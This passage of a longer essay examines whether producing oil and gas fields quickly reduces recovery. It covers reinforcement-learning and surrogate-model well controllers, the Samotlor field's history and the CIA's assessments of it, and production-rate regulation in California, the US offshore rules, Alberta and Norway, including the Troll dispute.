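In the published example, the reservoir that stood in for the real one differed from the planning model. Because of this difference, applying the long-term plan without corrections lost 6.4 per cent of NPV. With the lower controller, the loss was 0.5 per cent.

Both reservoirs were simulated, so the results test the principle rather than field performance. If the plan is too fast because the upper model left out coning, the lower controller can't correct it, since it only corrects wells that depart from the plan. The arrangement also relies on field staff continuing to score the lower controller on how closely it follows the plan, even in a month when sales are poor.

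### Controllers that learn from simulated fields

In the usual closed loop for managing a reservoir, engineers refit a set of reservoir models to the latest data every few months and optimize the remaining schedule again, which can take many thousands of simulations each time. Reinforcement learning does this computation in advance by training a policy on many simulated fields. The trained policy then turns new measurements into well settings almost immediately.

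Nasir and Durlofsky (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal well control in subsurface systems*, trained a neural network to set the pressures of five producing wells and four injection wells. The network received only what an operator could measure, such as flow rates, well pressures and the share of water, with random errors added. It had no data on where the oil and water were in the rock. The wells ran at fixed settings for the first 200 days, and the network then set new pressures every 200 days, seven times in all.

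The reward was NPV over the field's life of 1,600 days, or about 4.4 years, at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Training also multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each time step of delay, which raised the effective discount rate to about 12 per cent a year.

Nasir and Durlofsky compared the trained policy with several alternatives:

| Test fields | Compared with | Average gain in NPV, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
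| 45 two-dimensional fields | One schedule fixed in advance | 14.7 |
| 40 three-dimensional fields | One schedule fixed in advance | 32.7 |
| 3 two-dimensional fields | The usual closed loop | 3.8 |

The two large gains mostly measure the value of responding to data, because the fixed schedule was chosen without using any production figures and had to suit every possible version of the rock. The usual closed loop does use production figures, and the learned policy's gain over it was 3.8 per cent, measured on only three fields. The learned policy also needed fewer simulations, about 135,000 for training compared with about 560,000 for the usual closed loop over one field's life.

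Nasir and Durlofsky also compared the policy with a program given an exact description of the rock. On the three-dimensional fields, the policy earned only 1.9 per cent less on average. On the two-dimensional fields, it did better than the program in nearly half the cases, which they explain by noting that the program can get stuck at a local optimum instead of finding the best plan. The policy is therefore further from the best possible result than the comparison suggests.

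When training ran for many more than 500 rounds, the policy kept adapting to the training fields, but its performance on other fields no longer improved at the same pace. Nasir and Durlofsky therefore chose the version that performed best on fields outside the training set.

Oil left in the rock on day 1,600 adds nothing to the reward, so the reward favors running the field down by then. All the methods compared use the same cut-off, so their results cannot show any damage after it. If the lease ends on day 1,600, running the field down by then suits the operator, though perhaps not the owner of the oil.

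A follow-up paper, *Multi-Asset Closed-Loop Reservoir Management Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir and Durlofsky, 2022), trained one policy for four fields with different numbers of wells. The policy did almost as well as four separate policies and took about a third of the computing. The study limited how much a well's pressure could change from one step to the next, because operators avoid large jumps. The reward now included daily running costs, and production stopped as soon as a step lost money. This stopping rule prevents the late losses that van Essen and colleagues saw, but it depends only on the current step, so it would close a field during an unprofitable period even if later production could make up for the loss.

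### Replacing the simulator with a faster model

Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of simulations further by training a neural network to approximate the simulator. They then train the controller on this network. Any long-term damage that the network fails to reproduce does not lower the controller's score.

*Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* applies this to wells that produce through artificial fractures in tight rock. Lowering the pressure in such a well draws in more oil at first. It also leaves less fluid pressure to hold the rock open, so the weight above squeezes the fractures and pores. The simulator represents this with the formula

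$$k=k_0\,e^{-\alpha\,\Delta\sigma}$$

where $k_0$ is the original permeability, $k$ is the permeability after the squeeze, $\Delta\sigma$ is the increase in stress on the rock and $\alpha$ is the rock's sensitivity to it. If a certain increase in stress halves the permeability, twice that increase cuts it to a quarter. A controller that pulls hard in the first months may therefore lower the well's output for the rest of its life, even where there is no water to draw in.

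The neural network learned to predict total oil production from a schedule of about 20 pressure settings, typically after training on 50 to 150 simulations. An optimizer then searched for the schedule with the highest predicted production. The results were within a few per cent of the full simulator's cumulative production and required as little as a thousandth of the computation. The larger errors came mainly from schedules near the edge of the training data and from searches that ended at a local optimum.

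Errors at the edge of the data matter more for optimization than for ordinary forecasting, because an optimizer searches for the highest predicted output and is likely to settle on schedules for which the prediction is too high. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing training schedules similar to those the optimizer would try, and they checked its final choices in the full simulator. Operators who skipped that check to save time would have no warning that a schedule would produce less oil than predicted.

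*Efficient Geothermal Well-Control Optimization via Diffusion-Surrogate Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy for controlling geothermal wells on a surrogate model of a hot, fractured reservoir. Cold injected water can reach the producing wells before the rock has warmed it, which is the geothermal equivalent of water coning. For this reason, the paper argues against maximizing heat output at each step and instead rewards NPV over the whole production period. The policy did about as well as one trained directly on the full simulator. But it chooses injection rates from a complete map of underground temperature and pressure, which no operator has, whereas Nasir and Durlofsky's policy uses only well data.

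### When the score leaves out a cost

All these studies test their controllers in a simulator that includes the delayed damage. If a controller draws water towards a well in the first year, the water arrives later in the same simulation and lowers the same NPV. The results therefore show what a controller can do when its model includes the damage, but not how it behaves when the model omits it. None of the oil studies trains a controller in a simulator that leaves out an effect such as coning and then tests it in one that includes it.

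Reactive control is the nearest substitute for a short-horizon optimizer, since it ignores how today's flow affects later water production. In Siraj and colleagues' simulations, it cost between 6 and 18 per cent of undiscounted NPV. However, reactive control follows a fixed rule, so a program that searched for the highest short-term score could do either more damage or less.

*Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (Fotias and Gaganis, 2026) comes closer to the question. It simulates a site where three wells inject carbon dioxide into deep rock for permanent storage, while eight others remove salty water to relieve the pressure. The controller changes the rates every two years over a 40-year horizon. Its reward is based on the present value of the gas that stays underground, minus the cost of treating the water, plus a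 small bonus for keeping the storage rate within a target range.

Fotias and Gaganis first tested how much information a controller needs. A controller given only the latest two years of well readings scored 18.3 at the end of training. One also given all the earlier readings scored 19.6, the same as a controller given the pressure and gas throughout the rock. The full well records therefore contained almost all the useful information about the hidden state of the site, but a controller had to learn from simulations how to interpret them.

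The reward treats gas as stored if it is injected and the producing wells do not bring it back up, so gas that leaked out elsewhere would still count as stored. In one scenario, Fotias and Gaganis added a leak to the simulator and a penalty for gas building up in the leakage area. They then let the controllers adapt over 800 more simulated decisions.

Retraining a controller directly in the leaking site ended with a score of −5.6. The alternative was to correct a learned model of the original site with data from the leaking one, then train the controller on the corrected model. The best version of this method reached 10.6, but the worst ended at −16.0. Fotias and Gaganis did not repeat the training with different random starting points, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

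The controllers could adapt because Fotias and Gaganis had put the leak and its penalty into the simulator. They leave problems of unknown type or location to future work. At a real site, a controller with the original reward would keep receiving credit for escaped gas until someone found the leak and changed the reward.

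## What happened in fields that were produced fast

Samotlor, in West Siberia, was the largest oil field in the Soviet Union. For more than forty years, people who agree about its production record have disagreed about whether producing it quickly reduced the amount of oil that could be recovered.

The CIA's *Samotlor Oilfield* (1983) reports that the field's output rose from 15,000 barrels a day in 1969 to nearly 3.2 million in 1980, a quarter of all Soviet oil. Soviet operators began injecting water soon after production started, whereas Western companies usually waited until a field had produced for some time and then used treated water. At Samotlor, the operators used untreated water from the lakes above the field. The water made clays in the rock swell and clog parts of the reservoirs. The CIA concluded that by pushing output to the limit so early, the Soviets had damaged the field,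 limited how much oil could ultimately be recovered and made it much more expensive to prevent a steep decline.

Water also reached the wells early. The CIA's *A Discussion Paper on Soviet Petroleum Production* (1977) cites a 1972 study of 102 Samotlor wells, done three years after production began. Water already made up 12 to 14 per cent of the liquid from these wells, and the study attributed it to coning rather than bad cement around the wells. At Romashkino, an older Soviet field of similar size, the water share took 18 years to reach 10 per cent.

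### How the output target rewarded haste

Early water injection helped Soviet oil managers meet their yearly production plans. The extra pressure raised the output of each well, so they needed fewer wells to meet a given target. It also pushed oil to the surface without pumps, at least for a while. Treating the lake water would have taken money and time immediately, while much of the benefit would have come years later, under other plans and perhaps other managers.

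Samotlor also had to make up for shortfalls elsewhere. In 1975, national output was 14 million tonnes below its original target, even though West Siberia produced 148 million tonnes instead of the planned 120 to 125 million. In 1973, planners still expected Samotlor to peak at 100 million tonnes a year, or about 2 million barrels a day. By 1977, they expected 130 million. The same pressure held back exploration, because exploratory wells, unlike wells in known fields, usually don't add to the current year's output. In 1976, 10 million of the 12 million metres that the Soviet oil ministry drilled were for developing known fields.

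The planners had reason to know that a very high peak would be brief. The energy economist Andrey Konoplyanik (2025), in *Уроки Самотлора* ("Lessons of Samotlor"), quotes G. G. Vakhitov, who headed the national oil research institute and helped to lead work on the field's development plan. Researchers had calculated how long the field could sustain different levels of output if its operators used every available means:

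| Output, million tonnes a year | Years the field could sustain it |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 12 |
| 110 | 10 |
| 125 | 6 |
| 155 | 1 |

After a meeting in January 1975, the oil minister capped output at 120 million tonnes. In the autumn of 1977, after his death, officials proposed raising the cap to 140 million, when output was already 130 million. Output reached 158.9 million tonnes in 1980.

These figures are evidence of a short horizon, but not of lost oil. The ministry chose the ceiling to keep output stable, and a field's output can decline from its peak early because its operators extracted the oil sooner, even if no oil was lost.

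Managers who resisted the plan risked losing their posts. In December 1987, the heads of three West Siberian production associations refused to accept the output that the ministry and the regional party committee wanted for 1988. Within days, Viktor Ott, whose association ran Samotlor, was on his way to Cuba as an oil adviser, and another of the three was demoted. Ott later said that the field had been designed for 100 to 120 million tonnes a year and had been seriously overloaded, though he would not say it had been ruined.

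Short horizons were not the only cause. Vakhitov says Soviet engineers favoured injecting water from the start partly because they expected it to give high recovery as well as cheap early oil, and that they paid too little attention to how uneven the rock was. Engineers who thought this way could have damaged Samotlor even with a fifty-year plan.

The state may also have gained from selling early. Oil prices peaked at 41 dollars a barrel in 1980, when Samotlor's output also peaked, and collapsed in 1986, so oil held back in 1980 might have sold for much less. Any such gain was luck rather than planning, and early income makes up for lost oil only if the owner uses it well. Konoplyanik estimates that in 1988 about a quarter of the country's foreign earnings from oil exports paid for food to replace domestic crops that had gone to waste after harvest, and roughly another quarter paid for imported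 equipment that never worked.

### Testing the CIA's judgment

The Soviet government treated its oil reserves as a state secret, and the CIA's analysts had little recent data from the field and no reliable series for its recent output until late 1982. They relied on reservoir simulations of two cases, one assuming large reserves and many new wells and the other assuming small reserves and few new wells. Both cases started from the field's condition in the early 1980s, so neither could show how much oil slower production in the 1970s would have recovered.

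In 1977 the CIA had been more cautious. It said Soviet methods had caused premature coning at Samotlor and other fields, but it was uncertain how much of the fall in expected recovery came from this damage. The original Soviet estimates had looked too optimistic even for perfectly managed reservoirs.

The agency's wider forecasts were also disputed. In 1977 it predicted that Soviet oil output would peak by the early 1980s at 11 to 12 million barrels a day and then fall, and that by 1985 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe would need to import at least 3.5 million barrels a day. President Carter cited the agency's work to support his energy plan, and newspapers suspected that someone had adjusted the figures to suit him. In *The Soviet Oil Situation*, staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign of this. They also consulted about two dozen oil experts, most of whom thought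 the work important but regretted that it did not explain its methods. Nearly all doubted that the Soviet Union would become a net importer.

*The Soviet Oil and Gas Industry* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reviewed the dispute. The CIA had by then raised its forecast of Soviet oil output in 1985 to between 10 and 11 million barrels a day, while the Economist Intelligence Unit, a British research firm, expected 14 million. Much of the gap came from different views of how quickly Soviet industry could improve its drilling and equipment. The two also counted reserves differently. The CIA put "proven" reserves at 30 billion barrels, and the British firm put "proven and probable" reserves at 102 to 110 billion.

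The Office of Technology Assessment criticized the CIA for extrapolating the rise in water too simply. The CIA's method implied that water would make up 65 to 80 per cent of the liquid from Soviet wells by 1980. The actual share was 51.8 per cent in 1978, and the plan for 1980 was 57 per cent. The office thought no final verdict was possible on whether early injection reduced ultimate recovery. Soviet experts claimed average recovery of 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 32 to 33 per cent in the United States, but the two countries may have calculated the figure differently.

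The office thought national output would most likely stay near its 1980 level of about 12 million barrels a day. It averaged 11.9 million in 1985, according to the CIA's *Soviet Oil Production Through 1990* (1986). The Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Oil Outlook Less Promising in 1990s* reports that it reached a record 12.4 million in 1987, after a huge campaign of drilling and well repairs. The CIA had been too pessimistic about the country as a whole. It had also expected output at Samotlor to slump before 1980 if the Soviets pushed it past 130 million tonnes a year. The Soviets exceeded that level, and the field's output kept rising until 1980.

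The agency's 1983 forecast for Samotlor did better, at least at first:

| Year | CIA forecast of 1983, barrels a day | Later reports, barrels a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | About 2 million | About 2.1 million |
| 1990 | Close to 1 million, with a range of 0.9 to 1.7 million | Less than 1.4 million in early 1992, including nearby fields |
| 2000 | Close to the end of the field's economic life | About 300,000 in 1996 and up to 600,000 in 2009 |

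The 1985 figure follows from Konoplyanik's statement that output fell by a third in five years. The 1992 figure comes from the Oil & Gas Journal's *Western Siberia Leads Slide in Former U.S.S.R.'s Oil Production* (1992) and covers the whole production association, so Samotlor itself must have produced less. The 1992 figure is consistent with the CIA's forecast but too imprecise to confirm it. Clarke's *Samotlor Oil Field, West Siberia, USSR* gives a much smaller decline, perhaps 25 per cent from the peak, which is hard to reconcile with the fall of a third by 1985.

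Even if the CIA forecast the decline accurately, it could have been wrong about the cause. By 1991 the association was receiving only 40 to 60 per cent of the equipment and materials it needed, and its old pipelines were leaking large amounts of oil. Output then fell to about 300,000 barrels a day during the economic collapse after the Soviet Union broke up. Gulf Times reports that it had doubled by 2009, after new owners working with BP brought in modern recovery methods. Output would not have recovered this way if the rock had been permanently damaged, so neglect caused at least part of the decline.

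The same article cites a book by Vagit Alekperov, head of the Russian oil company Lukoil, describing damage that would be permanent. According to the book, operators injected water at a higher pressure than the rock could withstand and cracked it, so water injected later ran through the cracks instead of sweeping oil out of the pores. Fast-moving water also bypassed the rock through fractures in Kleppe and Morse's simulated block, but at Samotlor the operators would have made the fractures themselves.

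Samotlor's total output is the strongest evidence against the CIA's judgment. In 1983 the agency estimated that the field had originally held 15 to 20 billion barrels of recoverable oil. By 2025 it had produced more than 2.8 billion tonnes, or over 20 billion barrels, and Konoplyanik reports that the remaining reserves would last 47 years at the current rate. Part of the difference may come from where the field's boundaries are drawn. The CIA's range depended largely on those boundaries, and the agency warned that Soviet officials might move them outwards to hide the decline.

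The CIA was more accurate in predicting that the oil would become expensive to produce. Samotlor had about 4,500 wells in 1981, and its operators have now drilled more than 20,000. More than 90 per cent of the liquid from the wells is water. The CIA expected the field to be near the end of its economic life when the water share reached about 95 per cent, but Samotlor was still producing around 400,000 barrels of oil a day at roughly that share.

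### Cases where faster production did no visible harm

Some operators have sped up their wells and reported more oil. Ventura and Temansja (1991), in *Increasing Withdrawal Rates Add Oil Reserves in Java Sea Area*, describe how their employer, Maxus, resized pumps 44 times in 37 wells between 1988 and 1990 to draw more liquid from nine fields off Sumatra. The average change cost 68,000 dollars and raised a well's output by 183 barrels of oil a day and, by their estimate, its recoverable reserves by 183,000 barrels. Water's average share of the liquid rose only from 83 to 84 per cent. Neighbouring wells showed no change, so the extra oil does not seem to have come from them. Six of the 44 changes failed to raise either output or reserves, but Ventura and Temansja found no well whose ultimate recovery had fallen.

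Most of the added reserves were projected, not already produced. Ventura and Temansja extended each well's trend to the point where it would produce only 50 barrels of oil a day, which they took as the economic limit. In the Karmila A-2 well, the new pump raised the flow of liquid from 6,550 to 13,300 barrels a day. Fifty barrels is 0.8 per cent of the lower rate and 0.4 per cent of the higher one, so the operator could keep the well open until oil made up half as large a share of the liquid. In one of their projections, this difference accounts for 1.28 million barrels of extra oil, a fifth of the gain for the whole programme.

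Producing that 1.28 million barrels of oil would take at least 33 years, because at an oil share of 0.8 per cent or less, 13,300 barrels of liquid a day contain at most about 106 barrels of oil. By the end, the well would be bringing up about 265 barrels of water for each barrel of oil. Ventura and Temansja say that treating and disposing of extra water cost them very little, which makes a low oil rate a reasonable cut-off. At van Essen and colleagues' prices, an operator would close the well before it produced seven barrels of water per barrel of oil. The trend in Karmila A-2's oil share hardly changed after the new pump went in, so with a cut-off based on the ratio of water to oil, the same projection would show almost no gain, and no loss either.

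The Krisna A-9 well provides firmer evidence, although the amount of oil is smaller. Its output had fallen to 35 barrels of oil a day, below the economic limit, when a larger pump raised it to 71. The well produced another 60,000 barrels over about the next two years, adding 8 per cent to its total production. Without the new pump, the company would probably have closed the well.

The Java Sea programme shows what can happen when an operator pumps harder after water has reached a well. Karmila A-2, for example, had long been producing far above its critical rate. The programme didn't test whether a slower start would have delayed the water, which is closer to the question at Samotlor.

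Westphal and McMullan studied a gas well in the Gulf of Mexico that was produced fast from the beginning. It started up in November 1997 and peaked at more than 50 million cubic feet a day. Water arrived after about six weeks, and by August 1998 the well had stopped flowing. In their simulations, the production rate made no difference to recovery, and partial perforation would have recovered slightly less gas.

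They also had some evidence from the field. Instrument readings taken in the well after it stopped producing showed no gas left that it could produce, and an attempt to produce from a second well higher in the same sand had failed. But the figure of nearly 70 per cent recovery depends on the simulation, which also produced the estimate that the reservoir had held 4.7 billion cubic feet. The pressure record was incomplete, and they matched the simulation to it mainly by adjusting the size and strength of the aquifer. The result is also hard to apply to oil, because fast production can leave less gas trapped behind the water.

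Staff of the operating companies wrote or co-wrote both accounts. They had better data than the CIA, but also an interest in showing that their company had managed its wells properly. A company whose new pumps had ruined several wells would have less reason to publish the results.

### Shale wells as a closer comparison

Shale wells allow a more direct comparison, because a company can drill many similar wells in the same rock, then open the valves wide on some and restrict the flow from others. Opening the valve wide raises a well's output in the first year, but may lower its lifetime output if the fractures close, as in the simulations of stress-sensitive wells.

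Even a fair comparison can mislead if it ends too early. Suppose an open well produces 100 units in its first year and half as much in each year after that, for a total of 200. A restricted well produces 70 units in its first year and 60 in its second. Its operator then opens the valve fully, and output halves every year from then on, for a total of 190. After one year, the open well looks much better. After two, an engineer might project the restricted well's 14 per cent decline into the future, which would give a total of 490. But the valve was holding the output steady, so the engineer can learn little about the rock from the early decline.

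Engineers therefore need to follow both groups until the valves no longer limit the flow, and preferably for years afterwards. They also need to assign the valve settings at random, or at least compare wells with similar rock, length and fracturing. Otherwise, fast production will look better than it is if a company opens the valves widest on its best wells, and worse if it does so on wells in weak rock. Neighbouring wells can also draw on the same oil or gas, so an open well may produce some that a restricted well beside it would have produced.

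### What to compare a whole field with

Samotlor has no such group of similar fields. Romashkino comes closest, since it held its peak output for nine years. But its rock is different, its peak was only about half as high, and its operators redrilled it four times. Any estimate of the oil lost at Samotlor therefore depends on which hypothetical field the analyst compares it with.

Samotlor has already produced more than the 15 to 20 billion barrels that the CIA estimated were recoverable, so it shows no loss by that measure. Konoplyanik puts the oil originally in the rock at 6.2 to 7.1 billion tonnes, of which the field has produced 39 to 45 per cent so far. Further recovery typically stops being profitable at 30 to 50 per cent. *Oil and Gas Resources of the West Siberian Basin, Russia* (1997), published by the US Energy Information Administration, puts ultimate recovery at 24.7 billion barrels,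 or about half of the oil in the rock. These figures make it unlikely that haste ruined the field, but they do not rule out a large loss.

Vakhitov compares fields like Samotlor with a design in which operators inject water only around the edge of the field and produce slightly more slowly, which he says can raise the recovery factor by up to 5 to 10 per cent. If he means percentage points, even 5 points at Samotlor would be more than 2 billion barrels, over thirty times the Volve field's total production. But his comparison is general rather than a calculation for Samotlor, and it changes the position of the injection wells as well as the speed of production. The operators might have recovered much of that oil by moving the wells without slowing production.

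## Legal limits on production rates

More than fifty years after production began at Samotlor, experts still disagree about how much oil the field lost because it was produced too quickly. To prevent such a loss, regulators need a rule that companies can follow and inspectors can check. Some governments have capped production rates. Others impose a general duty to avoid losing oil, or require companies to submit production plans and report on them.

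Companies that share a pool have an extra reason to produce quickly. Oil flows towards low pressure regardless of who owns the land above it, so a company that slows down to protect the reservoir may lose oil to a neighbour that doesn't. A production limit on the whole pool removes that disadvantage.

### California's definition of the maximum efficient rate

The California Public Resources Code's *Recommendation Of Maximum Efficient Rates Of Production* (2007) defines MER in a single sentence. The sentence dates from 1957 and was still in the California Public Resources Code in December 2025. Its main phrases work as follows:

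| Words in the definition | What they do |
| --- | --- |
| "highest daily rate of production" | Make the limit a single number rather than a schedule for the life of the field |
| "sustained economically" | Rule out a rate that the company could keep up only at a loss |
| "from existing wells and facilities" | Tie the limit to today's equipment, so a better well can change it |
| "for a reasonable period" | Bring in time, without giving a number of years |
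| "without loss of economically recoverable ultimate production" | Count lost oil only if it would have been worth producing |

The definition does not include a discount rate, so a cap of this kind would rule out the fast plan in the two-plan example, even for an owner who discounts at 20 per cent a year and would be better off with it.

Costs still affect the limit, because they determine which oil is worth producing. In a reservoir like Kleppe and Morse's fractured block, a rise in the cost of water disposal could lower the MER even if the rock stayed the same.

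Engineers who must give a specific number may also arrive at a range. In *Petroleum reservoir engineering support* (1986), the firm Evans, Carey and Crozier recommended an MER for the 26R reservoir at Elk Hills, a US government oil field in California. The firm's instructions set the current rate of 20,000 barrels a day as the conservative end of the range. They also fixed the injection policy, under which the operator would replace 105 per cent of the volume it took out, to make up for gas that seemed to be escaping into the rock above. The firm proposed about 29,000 barrels a day, nearly 50 per cent more, as an interim rate for the next six to nine months. It said that such a valuable reservoir deserved more than a one-month study.

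California's law sets no standard for proving a loss, and its limits are only recommendations. For pools where running the wells at capacity would reduce ultimate production, a committee of oil producers proposes an MER and how to divide it among the producers. The state's oil and gas supervisor can endorse the recommendation, object to it or issue a different one, but producers don't have to comply in any of these cases. The law does declare it lawful for them to agree to comply, probably because an agreement among competitors to limit output could otherwise look like a cartel. The committee must give the supervisor its records, and its recommendations are open to the public, so outsiders can check whether it is protecting the reservoir or the oil price.

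### Choosing what the cap should maximize

A legislature could avoid the vagueness of "economically" and "reasonable" by capping production at the rate that gives the greatest recovery. But McFarland, Springer, Monash and Lohrenz at Los Alamos compared six definitions of MER in *A simulation study of MER for gas-water reservoirs* (1978) and judged a cap based purely on greatest recovery unreasonable.

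Other gas simulations show how such a cap could fail. In one reservoir with a strong aquifer, the fastest rate tested recovered the most gas, so the cap would not restrict production. In the weak-aquifer reservoir that Knapp and colleagues simulated, the slower rate recovered more gas. If each further reduction in the rate recovered slightly more, the cap would keep falling, no matter how many extra years the owner had to wait for the gas.

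*Optimization of natural gas production by waterflooding* (Mantini and Beyer, 1979) models a gas reservoir with a few equations for its volume, mass and pressure, in which the operator controls the rates of gas withdrawal and water injection. The paper derives the best way to run the reservoir under several physical and economic definitions of the optimal rate, and discusses how the result depends on the prices of gas and water. A regulator who bases a production cap on one of these definitions is therefore choosing an objective for the operator, even if the law describes the cap as technical.

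### The US offshore rules

As of August 2026, *Subpart A—General* of the US federal regulations (eCFR) still defines MER as the maximum sustainable daily rate that permits economic development of a reservoir "without detriment to ultimate recovery". But offshore operators no longer have to establish one routinely.

According to the Minerals Management Service's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the government began requiring a maximum production rate for every offshore well and a maximum efficient rate (MER) for every reservoir in 1974, during a period of oil shortages. In 1988, the agency, which then regulated offshore production, limited the MER requirement to "sensitive" reservoirs, mostly oil reservoirs with gas caps. In 2010 it dropped most of the remaining limits. It said that determining and maintaining the rates was a significant burden on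 operators, and that thirty years of experience showed it could conserve oil largely without them.

Experience could show that the limits were a burden, but it is weaker evidence that they saved no oil, because nobody can observe what a capped reservoir would have yielded without the cap. After 1988 the agency could observe reservoirs that had no MER, but these were the ones nobody expected to be sensitive to production rate. Simulations such as those of Beveridge and colleagues, in which faster production did not reduce recovery in any of five Alberta pools, make the decision more plausible.

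The old rule also relied heavily on the companies it restricted. According to the copy at OMB.report, the operator proposed the MER for each sensitive reservoir and could later propose a revision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for production rates* gave little help in deciding which reservoirs were sensitive. It defined a sensitive reservoir as one where high rates reduced ultimate recovery, and a high rate as one above the MER. Since the MER was the highest rate that did no harm, an operator had to know how the reservoir would respond before applying either definition.

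In 2010 the agency redefined a "sensitive" reservoir as any reservoir where the production rate affects ultimate recovery, which includes gas reservoirs that lose gas when produced too slowly. It kept the definition of a "nonsensitive" reservoir as one where high rates do not decrease recovery, so a gas reservoir with a strong aquifer can meet both definitions.

The current rules, in the eCFR's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, begin with a general duty to produce at rates that provide for "economic development while maximizing ultimate recovery". A 2007 draft would have required only that companies avoid harming recovery, but the agency went back to the older, stricter wording. This duty combines two goals but doesn't specify how much money a company must give up for more oil. Hierarchical optimization would settle this by ranking the goals and setting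 a tolerance.

The regional supervisor, an official of the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, makes the decisions in particular cases. Who has to make the case depends on what the company wants to do:

| Decision | Who has to make the case |
| --- | --- |
| Capping the rate of a well or reservoir | The supervisor, who must determine that an excessive rate "could harm ultimate recovery" |
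| Producing gas from the cap above an oil reservoir | The company, which must get approval first; the supervisor decides whether the request maximizes ultimate recovery |
| Producing several reservoirs through one well | The supervisor, who must approve unless "conclusive evidence" shows that it would be unsafe or reduce ultimate recovery |

Under these rules, a supervisor who is unsure how a request would affect recovery has grounds to refuse the sale of gas from a gas cap but has to approve combining several reservoirs in one well. Conclusive evidence of lost recovery will be rare before production starts, because it requires predicting how the reservoirs would perform with and without the shared well.

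A company that asks to produce gas-cap gas or combine reservoirs must submit two estimates of recoverable reserves, one assuming the supervisor approves the request and one assuming the supervisor refuses. The supervisor may also ask for a reservoir simulation. Identifying overproduction requires comparing the two estimates, but the company seeking approval makes both.

The same rules are much more precise about gas that companies burn or release at the platform. Larger facilities must measure this gas with meters accurate to within 5 per cent. In many situations, companies need permission to burn or release gas for more than 48 hours, and they pay royalties on gas they could have avoided wasting. The government can charge for this loss because a meter records it, whereas no meter records the oil that stays in the rock because water has gone around it.

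### Alberta's separate questions

Alberta's regulator held a hearing in November 1964 to review how it set maximum production rates for wells and pools, according to the Energy Resources Conservation Board's *Report and Decision on review of plan for maximum oil production rate* (1965). After output rose in the early 1970s, it held another hearing on the subject, which sat for five days between 27 March and 9 April 1974.

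The resulting report, the Energy Resources Conservation Board's *Sensitivity of crude oil recovery to production rate* (1975), covers whether the production rate affects recovery, whether the board needs to monitor that effect, and whether it needs to regulate the rate. Separating these questions is useful because a board could accept that most pools are not rate-sensitive and still monitor production to find the exceptions.

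The same proceeding produced the Energy Resources Conservation Board's *Need or otherwise for the continuation of proration* (1975). Proration meant limiting Alberta's oil output to market demand and dividing that amount among producers. A well's output could therefore be limited for reasons unrelated to its reservoir. If the limit also kept water away from the well, abolishing it because demand had risen would remove that protection.

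### Norway's duty to recover as much as possible

Norway's Petroleum Act of 1996 places a general duty on companies to recover as much of the petroleum in each deposit as they can within sound economics. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's English text calls this "Prudent production" and then covers development plans and production schedules. The government can impose a different schedule from the one it approved, according to the IEA's *Act 29 November 1996 No. 72 relating to petroleum activities*. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's more detailed *Regulations to Act relating to petroleum activities* cover field reports and monitoring of the deposit during production.

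A duty of this kind can also require a company to act quickly. The Norwegian Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's *Recovery of proven resources*, a chapter of a 2011 white paper, describes many measures to recover more oil as time-critical. If a company waits until its platform is worn out or unprofitable, extra wells may no longer be worth drilling. The ministry estimated that raising recovery from the fields then in operation by one percentage point would yield about 570 million more barrels.

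Several companies usually share a licence, and the ministry sets their voting rules. A decision typically needs a majority of the companies as well as a majority of the ownership shares, so that small owners have some influence and a reason to check the operator's work. An expert committee objected that small owners could use the same rules to block profitable projects, including ones that would recover more oil.

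### Gas against oil at Troll

Troll tested the Norwegian system because removing its gas lowers the pressure and makes its oil harder to recover. Operators usually produce the oil first in such fields. According to Equinor Industriminne's *World-record well on Troll*, about two-thirds of the gas is in Troll East. The oil that companies produce is in Troll West, in a layer that was originally 22 to 26 metres thick in one part and 12 to 14 metres in the other. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *The next chapter* says this thin oil zone was originally considered difficult to produce. Horizontal wells made production possible, and Troll was Norway's largest oil producer for several years.

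In 2005 the two companies that operated the field, Statoil and Norsk Hydro, disagreed about how quickly to sell the gas. Talley (2005), in *Statoil, Norsk Hydro Clash Over Troll Field Development*, describes the two proposals:

| | Statoil | Norsk Hydro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra gas, million cubic metres a day | 25 to 40 | 15 to 25 |
| New compressors | 2013 and 2016 | Two years later |
| Start of gas production from Troll West | 2016 | 2018 |
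| New export pipeline | Yes | No |

Hydro said that Statoil's plan could reduce oil recovery by around seven million barrels, or about 0.35 per cent of the field's estimated two billion recoverable barrels. An extra 40 million cubic metres of gas a day would have matched the energy in the lost oil in about four weeks. But most of this would have been gas sold earlier, not additional gas, since Hydro expected gas production to continue until about 2060.

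The uncertainty was probably more important than the estimate. Both companies had believed that there was only limited pressure communication between the eastern and western parts, but a well Hydro drilled between them in July 2005 cast doubt on this. If taking gas from the east lowered the pressure in the west, the damage to oil recovery might be irreversible, so Hydro wanted more time to study the results. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate similarly warned that "starting too early is likely to have major consequences for oil recovery".

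Statoil argued that its plan would reduce oil recovery only slightly and was the best way to manage both the oil and the gas. A person close to the project agreed that the plan might have the highest net present value, but said that so much gas could push down prices and leave no market for gas from other fields. Both companies could therefore claim to meet the duty to recover as much as possible within sound economics.

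According to Beckman (2007), in *Offshore Europe*, a study by Hydro and Statoil at the directorate's request found that production at Troll also affected pressure in the surrounding area, from the Gjøa field in the north-east to Brage in the south-west. A rule based only on Troll's recovery would not have accounted for these effects.

The government refused the faster plan on 18 October 2007, when the new energy minister, Åslaug Haga, wrote that she would not approve "accelerated gas production" (Quinlan, 2007, *New gas pipe quashed*). By then the two companies had merged their oil businesses, and StatoilHydro (2007) recommended stopping the project because it depended on higher gas permits. Quinlan writes that observers saw the refusal as a demonstration of Haga's green credentials, so it isn't clear how much weight she gave to the oil.

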